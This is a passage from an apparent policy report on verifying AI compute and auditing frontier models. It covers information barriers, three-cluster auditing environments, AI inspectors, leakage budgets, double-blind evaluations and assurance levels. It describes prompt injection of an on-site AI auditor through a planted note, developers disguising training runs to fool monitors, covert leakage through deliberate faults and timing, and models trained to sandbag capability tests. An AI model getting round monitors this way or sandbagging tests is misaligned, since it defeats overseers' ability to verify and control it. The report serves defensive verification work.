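Private cloud services provide a partial precedent for a log that outsiders can check continuously. Apple's published design for Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from its customers' devices, includes a public append-only log of the software on its servers. A phone sends its data only to a server whose attested software is in that log. Anyone can watch for new entries, but Akkus and Rimac note that the software behind the service is confidential, so users can't rebuild it and must trust Apple's published measurements. The log covers software releases, which are rare and meant to be public, whereas a developer would not want to publish every access to its weights. It could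 instead publish the Merkle roots and show the entries only to an inspector.

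## Local measurement and remote expert interpretation

To find out why someone loaded the weights onto machine 412 at 02:10 on a Sunday, a reviewer may need repair tickets, staff rotas and a record of what the machine sent afterwards. The developer will not want any of this to leave its site, and it will be even less willing to release the network traffic whose hashes a tap has recorded. But few people can judge such evidence, and they work for a regulator or a foreign government and can't travel to a data centre every time a reading looks odd.

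The instruments and confidential data therefore have to stay on site, and experts elsewhere can receive only what both sides have agreed to release.

### Nuclear precedents

The plutonium detectors from nuclear arms control are information barriers, which measure something secret and release only an agreed answer. They are necessary because a detailed radiation spectrum would also reveal how a warhead works. Cankaya describes two such systems, CIVET and TRIS. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect in full, and it gives inspectors only a "go" or "no go". TRIS uses custom hardware that only analyzes compressed radiation spectra. It compares each spectrum with one recorded earlier from a reference warhead, so a match is meaningful only if that warhead was real.

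The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) leaves cameras and radiation detectors running unattended in the nuclear plants it monitors. Many of these devices send encrypted, signed recordings to the agency's offices, where inspectors review them between visits.

The nuclear test-ban organisation in Vienna runs a network that is planned to have more than 300 stations. The network monitors for explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles. Member states can have both the raw data and the organisation's analysis. The organisation's staff work out when and where an event happened and how strong it was, but the treaty leaves the final judgement about what the event was to the states.

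AMC Insights (2026) proposes an AI monitoring network that draws on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization. This could work for readings that a state doesn't mind sharing, perhaps including a building's total power draw. Prompts and weights are more like warhead designs, so they need an information barrier. But AI inspectors couldn't rely on the same few questions for decades, as warhead inspectors can, because a cheating developer can keep finding new ways to disguise a training run.

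### One odd recording, five arrangements

Suppose the developer declares that 64 of its chips served customers with the approved model for six hours on a Sunday night. The regulator's electrical-current probes recorded a short dip in power every three seconds. Weight updates during training cause dips like these, but an inference program that handles requests in regular batches, a software test, or a faulty power supply might cause them too.

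The regulator employs a specialist in another city who could probably identify the cause from the full recording. The developer refuses to send it, because a recording with millions of readings a second might reveal details of the model, and attackers have used such recordings to extract secret keys from other kinds of chip. The two sides could settle on any of five arrangements:

| Arrangement | What leaves the site | What the specialist can learn | How it fails |
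|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no output | "Fits" or "does not fit" | Which chips to ask about | The test misses a new disguise |
| Summary features | A short list of agreed numbers | Which explanations are likely | The telling feature is not on the list |
| Program sent in | A verdict | The answer to a specific question | The program has a flaw, or its author asked the wrong question |
| AI inspector | One of a few fixed answers | The answer to a question that needs several steps | The AI makes a mistake or the developer tricks it |
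| Expert in a secure room | An agreed report, and whatever the expert remembers | Almost everything on record | The expert leaks secrets or lacks the right tools |

An on-site device compares each chip's recording with the declared work and releases one yes-or-no answer per hour. The remote specialist might learn that 64 chips failed this check for six hours, but not why, and can only ask for an investigation.

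What the box flags depends on what it was trained to recognize. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a one-class verifier, which learns only from recordings of training. In tests on a single GPU, language-model training had a distinctive pattern over time. A box that used this method could miss training that doesn't follow the usual pattern. A box trained instead on the approved model's inference would detect more disguised training, but it would also flag the faulty power supply.

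**Summary features.** At ten million readings a second, six hours of recording from one chip contain about 2 × 10^11 readings. The developer might agree to release 20 numbers calculated from them, such as the depth of the dips, the interval between them and the total energy used. The specialist sees that the interval stayed the same while the number of requests fell towards dawn, which makes the batch explanation less likely. The specialist then needs to know whether all 64 chips dipped at the same moment, as they would if they were training one model together, but can't find out unless one of the 20 numbers measures this.

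One study of what an auditor can learn from data-centre readings already keeps its raw readings from two real cases under access control and publishes computed outputs instead. Its public files, *TRACE artifact*, define 15 kinds of observation.

A developer that knows the list can try to keep every number on it normal. Rahman and Tajdari needed features such as cumulative energy and the relationship between power and memory use to detect some of the hardest disguises. A list drawn up before their experiments might have left out these features.

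The specialist writes and sends in a program that compares the timing of the dips across the 64 chips and works out whether the logged requests could have caused them. The developer reads the code, and a machine on site runs it on the full recording. The machine then sends out the finding that the dips were simultaneous and that the requests do not explain them.

OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated the principle with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. According to *Lawfare*, the demonstration showed how the parties could inspect the code together and then run it on private data from several organisations. *Lawfare* argues that people can check every byte of code and prove that it does its job, which nobody can do with a human inspector. This is true of short programs, but readers could overlook a leak or an error in a long one.

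By reading the program, the developer also learns what the specialist is looking for. It can't alter a recording that the probe has already committed to, but it can plan its next secret job to evade the same test.

**AI inspector.** A language model on site could follow up on its own findings. After detecting that the dips were simultaneous, it might search the repair tickets, find a software test scheduled for that night, and check whether the test used those 64 chips. It would then release one of a few fixed answers. But the developer could plant a note among the tickets saying that regular dips on these chips are normal and need no further checks.

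**Expert in a secure room.** Instead of working remotely, the specialist could travel to the site, study everything in a guarded room and leave without notes. This arrangement is the best for following an unexpected clue, but it protects secrets the least because the specialist will still remember what they saw.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a human inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without an array of tools. Missile inspection was easier because a banned missile is hard to hide in a truck, while servers used for secret training look like any others. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, according to AMC Insights.

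*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published in *AI Frontiers*, argues that states could verify a slowdown by placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's laboratories, without waiting for privacy tools that can withstand a state. The argument is fairly strong for a general slowdown, because inspectors who know a laboratory well might notice a large secret project from its staff and plans. It is weaker for interpreting an odd recording from 64 chips out of ten thousand. The inspections would also require each government to let its rival's inspectors see a great deal.

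A regulator could combine arrangements by collecting yes-or-no answers for every chip and using programs and visits only for the chips that fail.

### Inside the auditing environment

When rival states verify each other's compute, the programs and AI inspectors they use need to run on a computer that neither side can rig. Cankaya's design uses at least three small clusters on the prover's site, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters come from different supply chains and run different software, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Each is air-gapped, with no ordinary connection to the outside, and the whole installation might fit in three server racks.

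Cankaya designed the auditing environment for network traffic. A power recording could go through it in the same way, provided that the probe had committed to it at the time. The odd recording would then pass through these steps:

1. The verifier sends in the hashes that cover the six hours, over a one-way link.
2. The prover supplies the matching recordings and traffic, its manifest entries and the settings needed to repeat the work. Optical splitters give every cluster the same data.
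3. Each cluster hashes the data again, rebuilds the prompts and answers from the traffic, and checks them against the manifest.
4. Each cluster re-executes the claimed inference.
5. Each cluster screens the work for violations. It checks whether this was inference or training, whether the model had approval, and whether anyone used it for a forbidden purpose.
6. The clusters compare their verdicts.
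7. If the verdicts agree, the result goes out to both sides. If they found a violation, the result can point to the hashes of the suspicious data without revealing the data.

Re-execution in step 4 requires fast AI chips, which are too complicated for anyone to vet fully. Cankaya therefore splits each cluster into a small, simple computer that its owner trusts, called the instructor, and a fast machine that nobody has to trust, called the executor. The instructor sends the executor the prompt, weights and settings, but not the answer the prover claims the model gave. The executor returns its own answer, and the instructor compares the two.

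Keeping the claimed answer from the executor is important because the prover's intelligence service might have sabotaged the executor to return that answer without running the model. But the prover supplies the inputs, so it could still try to hide the answer in them, for example in an unused settings field. Strict rules on input format would make this harder.

Requiring all the verdicts to agree protects both sides. It prevents the prover from passing off a false clean result, which the verifier's cluster would contradict, and the verifier from sending out secrets disguised as a result, since the prover's cluster would have calculated something different. But a guilty prover can use its own cluster to block a guilty verdict, although the disagreement would lead to an investigation. The third party's result could at least suggest which of the other two clusters is wrong.

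The auditing environment needs tighter guarding than the data centre around it, because machines that the verifier controls handle the prover's weights and its customers' data there. A leak of a kilobit per second may be tolerable in a hall of AI chips, but Cankaya warns that even a few bits leaked from the auditing environment could matter. If several data centres shared one auditing environment, there would be fewer to guard, but they would have to send confidential data to it.

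Parts of the design have precedents. Aircraft, trains and spacecraft compare the outputs of redundant computers, though usually to catch faults rather than sabotage. In the TrustGuard research project, a small guard chip checks a complicated processor's work before any output leaves the system. Its prototype took 3,543 lines of hardware code, short enough that engineers might be able to prove it correct. But TrustGuard relies on a single guard chip that everyone trusts, and rival states have no chip that they all trust.

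Nobody has built the full environment. Cankaya has not settled how to install and power the machines securely, or who should make the transmitter that feeds data to all three clusters. Baker and colleagues' list of things that still have to be built also includes small clusters that rivals can jointly secure.

### How well AI inspectors do

Hausenloy and Li built an AI inspector for almost exactly the problem of interpreting an odd recording. According to Cankaya, they gave Anthropic's model Claude recordings of a chip's power draw, utilization, memory, clock speed and temperature. Claude returned a verdict, its confidence and the signals it relied on. In the demonstration, it classified work as training or inference and estimated the size of the model being trained or run.

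Cankaya gives no accuracy figure for the demonstration. Rahman and Tajdari's much simpler classifier did well on similar readings, so basic classification may not need a language model. A language model could be more useful for explaining an odd result and comparing the recording with documents.

In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) tested an AI inspector on software. The prover first hashes every file and signs the list. An AI auditor, meant to run inside a TEE, can then list, search and read the files. The verifier's own AI breaks a broad question into narrow ones, such as whether the code contains a particular function. The auditor can reply only with true, false, unsure or error, and a filter blocks anything else. In a typical session, the verifier can ask up to 40 questions, and the auditor can make up to 50 requests to the prover for each.

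The auditor and the prover both sign a running hash of everything that passes between them, so neither can later deny what the auditor saw. If a file doesn't match its hash on the list, the audit stops.

Rowstron used the system to check the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. Each audit had five questions. The two factual ones were whether the code implements the paper and whether there is good evidence that the paper's results came from it. The other three covered whether the code was complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. Rowstron repeated the audits with a randomly chosen wrong paper, and compared the original verdicts with those of a coding tool that had full access to the files.

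| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Right paper, two factual questions | 37 of 42 answers were "yes"; the other five seemed correct on human inspection |
| Wrong paper, two factual questions | All 42 answers were "no" |
| Right paper against wrong paper, other three questions | 18 of 63 answers changed |
| AI auditor against the tool with full access | 11 disagreements in 105 answers, none on the factual questions |

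The result for wrong papers is limited evidence that the AI would catch a cheater, because a randomly chosen paper usually describes a completely different program, while a cheater would present something nearly right. The best evidence on smaller mismatches is encouraging but limited to one case, an audit of Rowstron's own system in which the AI noticed that the code lacked question limits described in a draft of the paper.

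The 18 changed answers are more worrying because those three questions were about the code, which was the same both times. Rowstron says less than 20% of the answers changed, but that figure includes the 42 factual answers. Among the questions that called for judgement, 29% of the answers changed.

The 11 disagreements are not an error rate either, because in three of them both systems answered "yes" and differed only in their reasons. Both systems also used Google's Gemini models, so they could make the same mistakes without disagreeing, and Rowstron did not check every statement by hand. Some errors were clear. In one project, the source files were empty skeletons. The AI auditor correctly found that they did not implement the paper, but it also judged the code complete, because it retains no information between questions.

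The prototype was also less private than the design. Rowstron ran it on a desktop processor that only imitated a TEE, and the auditor sent the material it read to Google's model over the internet. A small open model could run inside the TEE instead, but would probably judge less well. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a possible remedy called Omega, a system whose attestation covers the language model as well as the AI agent's code, the user's inputs and the result. Omega would still depend on the chip maker, which rules it out for many rival states.

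The most serious weakness is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the AI in the material it reads, like the planted note among the repair tickets. Rowstron's system relies on deterrence rather than prevention. The prover has to plant the instructions before the audit, and the signed record then preserves proof of them. But only the prover can decrypt the detailed record, so the verifier would need the prover's cooperation or a court order to see the proof. The verifier can also ask the AI auditor whether the files contain such instructions, but an auditor that has already been fooled may say no.

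AI inspectors are also hard to use in Cankaya's environment, where a verdict requires the clusters to agree. If two inspectors disagreed as often as Rowstron's auditor and the coding tool did, they would block about one verdict in 13. The two sides could avoid this by running the same model on every cluster and making its output exactly repeatable, but one planted note could then mislead the inspectors on all the clusters.

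Clio, a related system built by Anthropic, analyses how customers use Claude and shows staff only high-level summaries. It has detected coordinated misuse, but according to Cankaya, Anthropic deliberately does not connect Clio's findings to automatic enforcement.

### Examining old evidence again

The main objection to judging evidence on site is that somebody has to choose the test in advance. If the device releases only "fits" or "does not fit", experts lose the chance to notice something in the full recording that nobody had thought to look for.

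In reply, Cankaya proposes keeping the evidence and examining it again later with better software, since the prover can't adapt a committed recording to a test invented a year later.

Rahman and Tajdari's experiments support this reply, because retraining their classifier let it detect disguises it had missed. A regulator that had kept the old recordings could run the retrained classifier on them and find disguised jobs that the original classifier had missed.

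Re-examination can find a clue only if the stored evidence still contains it. If the probes on the developer's ten thousand chips each took ten million two-byte readings a second, they would produce about 520 petabytes a month. At the disk prices that Cankaya and colleagues used for network traffic, storing a year of this would cost about €110 million. Keeping one reading in 256, which was still enough for Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, would cut the cost to about €430,000. But no software could recover a clue that was only in the discarded readings or that the probes never measured.

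Running a new test on old records also produces new false alarms. The developer's cluster records nearly 88 million chip-hours a year. If the new test wrongly flagged one chip-hour in a thousand, it would produce about 88,000 false alarms for a year of records. The regulator would then have to examine a sample or run the test only on records that already looked odd.

The threat of late discovery may deter a company that could be fined or lose its licence, but not a state that expects a decisive advantage within months.

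The two sides would also have to agree on who may introduce new tests. Cankaya suggests that the trusted computers could check that both the prover and the verifier have signed a program before running it. This would protect the prover from programs written to steal its secrets, but it would also let a guilty prover refuse to sign a program that would expose it. If the verifier could add programs alone, any update could put an honest prover's secrets at risk. An agreement could set a deadline for objections and let a third party decide whether they are justified, but the third party would need enough access to read the program and understand what it might reveal.

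## Limits on what may be disclosed

Even a check carried out honestly reveals something about the evidence, so the two sides have to agree on what must stay secret, from whom, and how much may leak.

| Secret | Who must not learn it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The verifier, competitors and most of the developer's own staff | Anyone who copies them has the model |
| Architecture and training methods | Competitors and rival states | They make it cheaper to build a similar model |
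| Training data | Competitors and the verifier | It may be valuable, personal or licensed from others |
| Customers' prompts and answers | The verifier, any government and most of the developer's staff | They may contain medical, legal or business secrets |
| Security details | Anyone who might attack, including the verifier | They show a thief where to start |
| Military use | Rival states | It reveals plans and weaknesses |
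| The verifier's tests | The developer | A developer that knows a test can prepare for it |

Position papers and vendors both treat the weights as the most important thing to keep secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that developers may want to hide them even from some of their own staff. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) note that seemingly harmless details can also be sensitive, including the size of the weights and of the software that serves the model. A log entry that records how many bytes a machine loaded would reveal the size of the weights.

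The verifier's test questions can accidentally leak into training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of the 31 models it examined.

### The leakage budget

A leakage budget is the agreed maximum of confidential information that checks may release over a period. The simplest way to calculate it is to count the possible answers. An answer with k possible values reveals at most log₂ k bits, so n answers reveal at most

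n × log₂ k bits.

Rowstron's AI auditor can answer only true, false, unsure or error, so each answer reveals at most 2 bits. If the regulator receives 3,000 such answers in a month, it learns at most 6,000 bits, or 750 bytes. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 110 million years to leak.

But 750 bytes could hold 23 secret 256-bit keys, or a paragraph listing the main settings of a training run. A verifier can extract such facts with yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities. For example, seven questions, starting with "Does the model have more than 64 layers?", could identify any number of layers from 1 to 128.

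Rowstron's example limit of 40 questions per session caps the leak at 80 bits, which Rowstron argues is too little to reveal a 256-bit key. That is true of a single session, but four sessions could leak up to 320 bits. The limit therefore has to apply to the total across all sessions and all verifiers who might pool their answers.

In honest use, most answers reveal much less than the maximum. If the regulator is already 99% sure that a record will pass, a yes-or-no result reveals 0.08 bits on average, and 3,000 such results reveal about 240 bits. The budget still has to be based on the maximum, because a dishonest verifier would ask questions whose answers it couldn't predict.

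A budget also has to limit which questions the verifier may ask. An agreement could require every question to test compliance with a named rule and forbid questions about keys or security. Records could be selected at random so the verifier can't target a particular customer.

Permitted answers can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose the regulator may ask how many customers used the model for chemistry, but not whether a particular customer did. If it asks about all 1,000 customers and then about all but one, the difference between the totals reveals whether the remaining customer did. Adding a small random error to each total would obscure the difference, but only if repeated questions are limited, because the regulator could otherwise average the error out.

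### Deliberate faults and timing

In Cankaya's auditing environment, a result can leave only if the two sides' computers agree. A malicious verifier could exploit this rule to leak secrets by having its computer inside the environment deliberately give a wrong answer. This would block the result, and the verifier outside would learn one bit from its absence. Cankaya proposes an agreed allowance for such faults, and anyone who exceeds it would come under suspicion.

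The allowance has to be small, because the verifier may also learn which check failed. If the verifier's computer can cause up to three faults in 3,000 checks, it can choose among about 4.5 billion patterns of faults, enough to send 32 bits. Releasing one result for a whole batch of checks would hide which check failed, but a single fault would hold up every result in the batch. Cankaya leaves open how much leakage from failures and retries would be acceptable.

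The time an answer takes can also carry information. When Rowstron used the AI auditor on its own software, one simple question took 16 seconds and another took 126. A verifier that could make an answer arrive at any chosen second within 20 minutes would gain about 10 bits, five times as much as from the answer itself. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, such as 20 minutes, but did not build this. At 20 minutes each, forty questions would take more than 13 hours. In Cankaya's design, the prover's relay sends results out in batches or at random times. Batches are safer if the verifier can repeat a question, because the verifier could average out random delays.

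Some measurements reveal too much to hand over. Counters that record a chip's low-level operations could help with compute accounting, but Gloria Z points to CounterSEVeillance, a group of attacks that used such counters to extract secrets from protected virtual machines. Those readings would have to stay in the auditing environment.

### Testing a hidden model with hidden questions

A safety test involves secrets on both sides, because the developer wants to hide its model and the evaluator wants to hide its questions. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), Anthropic and OpenMined tried a procedure for protecting both. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how it worked:

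1. Anthropic put a model on its own server and the institute put test questions on another. Each also supplied a made-up substitute in the same format.
2. A researcher used the substitutes to write the test program, and submitted it with rules about who would receive the result.
3. Both organisations read and approved the program. They could also check the attestation of the machine that would run it, an NVIDIA H100 with an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud.
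4. The model and questions travelled to the machine's protected memory over encrypted connections. The program ran, the researcher received the result, and the machine deleted what remained and shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, so the organisations spent almost all of the time agreeing on what to run. A regulator that wants thousands of tests would need one approval to cover many of them.

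The pilot demonstrated the procedure without putting any real secrets at risk. The model was GPT-2, which has been public since 2019, and the test used five rows from a public biology dataset. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. The pilot also did not establish whether a larger group of GPUs would leak information through the timing of their communication.

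In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced double-blind evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare the method to an exam whose questions the student has not seen. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested the model on unpublished questions from the benchmark group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

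The new design also lets each side hide parts of its code. Software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the protected memory. Trask and colleagues would also bar evaluators from using hidden functions that expose the model. But hidden code can still use ordinary arithmetic to hide a secret in the last digits of a score. A score out of 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values and carries about 10 bits, whereas a number with 15 freely chosen digits can carry about 50. The two sides therefore have to agree on the format of the result as well as the list of functions.

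Trask and colleagues are too optimistic in arguing that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break the secrecy, because the TEE.fail attack extracted keys from Intel and AMD machines without the makers' help. In this pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so the company that was not supposed to see the questions had physical access to the machine. Because the weights stayed in Google's own cloud, the pilot is weak evidence that a developer would entrust its weights to a machine hosted by a verifier.

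A regulator also needs to know that the tested model is the one customers use, because a developer could submit a safer model for testing. The regulator could check this by comparing the hash of the tested weights with the hash in the developer's inference records.

Some audits need access to a model's intermediate values as well as its answers. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe work with Pour Demain, a policy institute in Brussels, on letting auditors record and alter these values without holding the model's weights. They ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 GPUs. Confidential computing slowed these audits by 33 to 38%, compared with 5 to 7% for ordinary inference. Most of the extra delay arose because the auditing tool made the CPU send instructions to the GPU one at a time over an encrypted link.

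This kind of access uses up a leakage budget quickly. An auditor who exports 6,000 intermediate values of 16 bits each takes 96,000 bits, which is 16 times the regulator's monthly total of 6,000 bits. Pour Demain's design therefore restricts and monitors what auditors can export. Training data may be easier to protect in some cases, since an auditor may need only totals or search results. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has worked with OpenMined to let outsiders query a non-public training dataset without access to the model or the sensitive data.

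The organisations behind these reports have an interest in the success of the systems they describe. Google sells the confidential cloud service. Tinfoil, which published McCann-Sayles and Verma's account, sells the platform they used. OpenMined makes PySyft, the software used in both of its pilots, and seeks donations for it. The reports are good evidence that the systems run, but not that they would withstand a determined attack.

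### Storing and deleting evidence

The OpenMined pilots protected secrets partly by deleting them, so nobody can go back to the machine to check a disputed score. Each side could keep its own model, questions and code, along with signed hashes of the test's inputs, so that they could repeat the test later.

Checks on past chip use need the records themselves, which the prover in Cankaya's design keeps "for as long as needed". That could mean years, much longer than in one government precedent Cankaya cites. Until May 2026, US rules required civilian federal agencies at the highest level of logging to keep full recordings of network traffic for 72 hours.

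Whoever holds the keys to the stored evidence can obstruct a later investigation. In Rowstron's system, for example, the verifier can't read its copy of the AI auditor's detailed report if the prover loses the key. Splitting the key between the prover and verifier would stop either from reading the report alone, but either could still withhold its part. The agreement would have to treat a lost key or a refusal by the prover as a failed check.

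Long storage also conflicts with privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it and, in many cases, to erase it when the person it describes asks. It makes an exception where EU or national law requires a company to process the data. A legislature could therefore order the developer to keep records for a regulator, but a voluntary deal with an auditor or a demand from a foreign government might not qualify.

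Deletion would also make hashes impossible to reproduce. Suppose each hash covers 100 packets from different customers, as it might with a network tap, and the developer has to delete 1% of packets at random. The chance that all 100 packets behind a hash remain is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The developer could no longer reproduce about 63% of the hashes, even though it still had 99% of the data.

If the tap hashed each packet separately and combined the hashes in a Merkle tree, the developer could delete one of 100 packets, keep its hash and still prove that the other 99 were unchanged. The tap would need to hash each packet with its own random string, which the developer would delete along with the packet. Otherwise, someone could guess the deleted packet's contents and check the guess against the hash.

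A cheater could then claim that a customer had asked it to delete the incriminating packets. To prevent this, the regulator could draw its sample before the deletion deadline. A developer that deletes all but 3,000 sampled records out of ten million after 30 days keeps only 0.03% of them. But the regulator would have few old records to examine with new tests, and the developer would still need a legal basis for keeping the sample.

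### Claims that need more disclosure

Some claims are easy to check under a tight limit on disclosure. For example, a computer in the auditing environment can compare a model's hash with a list of approved models and release only a yes or no. Cankaya contrasts this with deciding whether someone used an approved model for a forbidden purpose, which requires judgement.

The purpose of a dual-use training run may be impossible to establish from the run itself. A vaccine developer and a weapons programme, for example, could use the same data, code and amount of compute to train a model that predicts how mutations affect a virus. Evidence of their intentions would be in contracts, emails and plans for using the model, which a laboratory might refuse to show. The verifier would need much wider access, or the agreement would have to replace the question of purpose with a rule that is easier to check.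 It could require approval for every model trained on certain data, for instance, but this would also burden the vaccine developer. Baker and colleagues add that checking compliance with a technical rule doesn't establish whether the rule achieves its policy aim.

A developer might train a dangerous model to do badly on capability tests so that it looks weak. Petrie and colleagues think FlexHEG could plausibly verify that no such training took place, but that doing so without revealing private information would be very difficult. The parties also could not easily list every dangerous capability in advance, so a model could pass all the agreed tests and still be dangerous.

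Military work creates a different kind of gap. If an agreement exempted 5% of the developer's cluster capacity for military use, the exempt chips could do more computing in a month than the draft treaty allows for a whole training run. Petrie and colleagues suggest a narrower promise, that certain models can run only on approved chips in known civilian data centres. This could help show that a state isn't secretly using those models in weapons, without opening its military computers to inspection. It would provide no evidence about models that the military trained on other chips.

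### Surveillance and theft

Customers' prompts are the most obvious target if monitoring is misused. A government could start by searching them for requests for help with weapons and later search the same records for dissent. Gloria Z considers the loss of personal privacy in the name of AI governance one of the worst possible outcomes, and proposes checking how a service handles prompts instead of having officials read them.

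In this design, every prompt passes through an attested program that applies safety filters and access controls. Flagged prompts go to a second protected system, which determines how to handle them under its own privacy rules. An auditor checks that the approved software is running on the machines but does not see the conversations. To enforce an age limit, a separate identity service could supply a zero-knowledge proof that a user is old enough without telling the AI company who the user is.

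The filter could still be used for surveillance if someone changed what it looked for. Publishing each version of the software would let outsiders notice the change, if they can also inspect the filter's list of forbidden topics. The service also has to prevent an operator from sending one person's prompts to a specially altered machine. Gloria Z suggests a public log of software releases and relays that hide who sent each request. These measures make targeting harder, but the timing and volume of requests can still identify people.

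The verifier could also try to steal from the prover through hidden channels, which splitters, relays and shielding are meant to close, or by recruiting inspectors and guards. Cankaya therefore suggests teams of inspectors from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. The prover would still have to protect itself against a whole team working for the same government.

Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also hinder innovation and concentrate information and power. They would limit verification to large-scale computing, constrain what taps and sensors can do, and require several parties to approve any enforcement through the equipment. In FlexHEG, the circuit that wipes a chip's keys after tampering is separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can sabotage the chip by triggering the wipe remotely.

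Outsiders could use the same tools to monitor governments. Gloria Z suggests that an independent auditor could use attestation to check that a government isn't using AI for surveillance. The government would first have to let the auditor inspect its software and account for all its machines, including those in its security services.

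## The outside checkers and their access

In the examples so far, a regulator has held the hashes, drawn the samples and asked the questions about the developer's cluster. Other organisations could do some or all of this work. They differ mainly in what entitles them to see evidence and whom they answer to:

| Party | Source of authority | Independence | Skill | Access to secrets | Duty to report |
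|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip vendor | Sales contracts and control of the chips' keys | Earns its money from the party it checks | Strong on hardware | Readings from the chips | Mostly to its own government, under export law |
| Hired auditor | Contract with the developer | Weak if the developer can replace it | Varies, but it can subcontract | Whatever the contract allows | To the developer's board, perhaps with a public summary |
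| Evaluator working inside the company | The developer's invitation | Better if it takes no payment, but it can lose access | Strong on models, less so on data centres | Broad, with exceptions | To the public, after redactions |
| Government institute | Usually a voluntary agreement | Free of the developer's money, but not of ministers | Strong in a few countries | Unreleased models and classified intelligence | To its government |
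| Regulator | Law | High, unless politicians interfere | Often thin | Whatever the law lets it demand | Set by law |
| Treaty body | Consent of the member states | Depends on who staffs it | It would have to recruit | What the treaty lists | To all member states |

Outside checkers with legal power often lack the technical skill to inspect AI systems, while those with the skill mostly depend on developers' goodwill. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but developers take part in its tests voluntarily. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also relies on voluntary agreements. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that in 2025 the US government refocused the centre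 on national security, including the search for backdoors in adversaries' AI. That focus makes China unlikely to accept the centre as a neutral judge.

A chip vendor can already check its customers' fleets, as NVIDIA does, but it would be reporting on the companies that buy its products. Both rival states might accept a treaty body, but it would have to borrow its first experts from national institutes and laboratories, and those experts would keep their existing loyalties. A national scheme could divide the work, with a regulator demanding the evidence, auditors examining it and the vendor supplying reference values for the chips.

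### Four levels of assurance

An audit of a developer can range from three weeks of questioning a chatbot to years of inspections, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They estimated in January 2026 when each level might be feasible, and their estimates for the last two levels assume large investments soon after that date.

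| Level | Length | Main evidence | What it can still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, a few internal documents, statements by staff | Undeclared training and any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | A partial view inside the model, samples of training logs, records of how the company allocated its chips, interviews | Fraud, and problems in areas nobody sampled | Early to mid-2026 |
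| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and training data, continuous monitoring, compute accounting backed by cryptographic records | Compromised monitoring equipment or chips | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, chips cut open, several separate audit teams | Entirely new tricks | Possibly late 2027 |

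The developer might claim that its cluster served one approved model last month and trained nothing. At AAL-1, an auditor could test the model but would have to take the developer's word for the rest. At AAL-2, the auditor could also use the model's statistical signature to check that customers were getting the same model, and could read the records of who used which chips. These checks would expose sloppy record-keeping, but a consistent set of false records would probably pass, because auditors at this level assume that the developer is not actively deceiving them.

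Hardware evidence becomes necessary at AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues' example of a conclusion at this level is that compute accounting confirms there were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed threshold. Auditors cannot establish this from interviews, so they need measurements of what the chips did. At AAL-3 they still assume that the measuring equipment works as intended. At AAL-4 they drop that assumption and attack their own verification system to test it. Brundage and colleagues describe the result as "treaty-grade" and have agreements between the United States and China in mind.

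The dates for the upper levels look too early. AAL-3 requires records that include "proof of training", and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow until about mid-2029 for a deployable proof of concept. AAL-4 requires attestation that withstands a hostile state, which Ansari rates as still needing research. Some of the 48 contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* also work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in demand for audits. But the paper openly called AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing.

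Cost is a weak reason for a large developer to refuse an audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. At Cankaya's figure of $100,000 a day for each group of 256 chips, the developer's ten thousand chips earn about $3.9 million a day, so a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost about six hours' revenue. The cost of even the lowest level might deter a start-up from launching a product.

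### Access levels for evaluators

A separate set of levels describes what an evaluator may see of a model. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels, which they match to three phrases in the Code:

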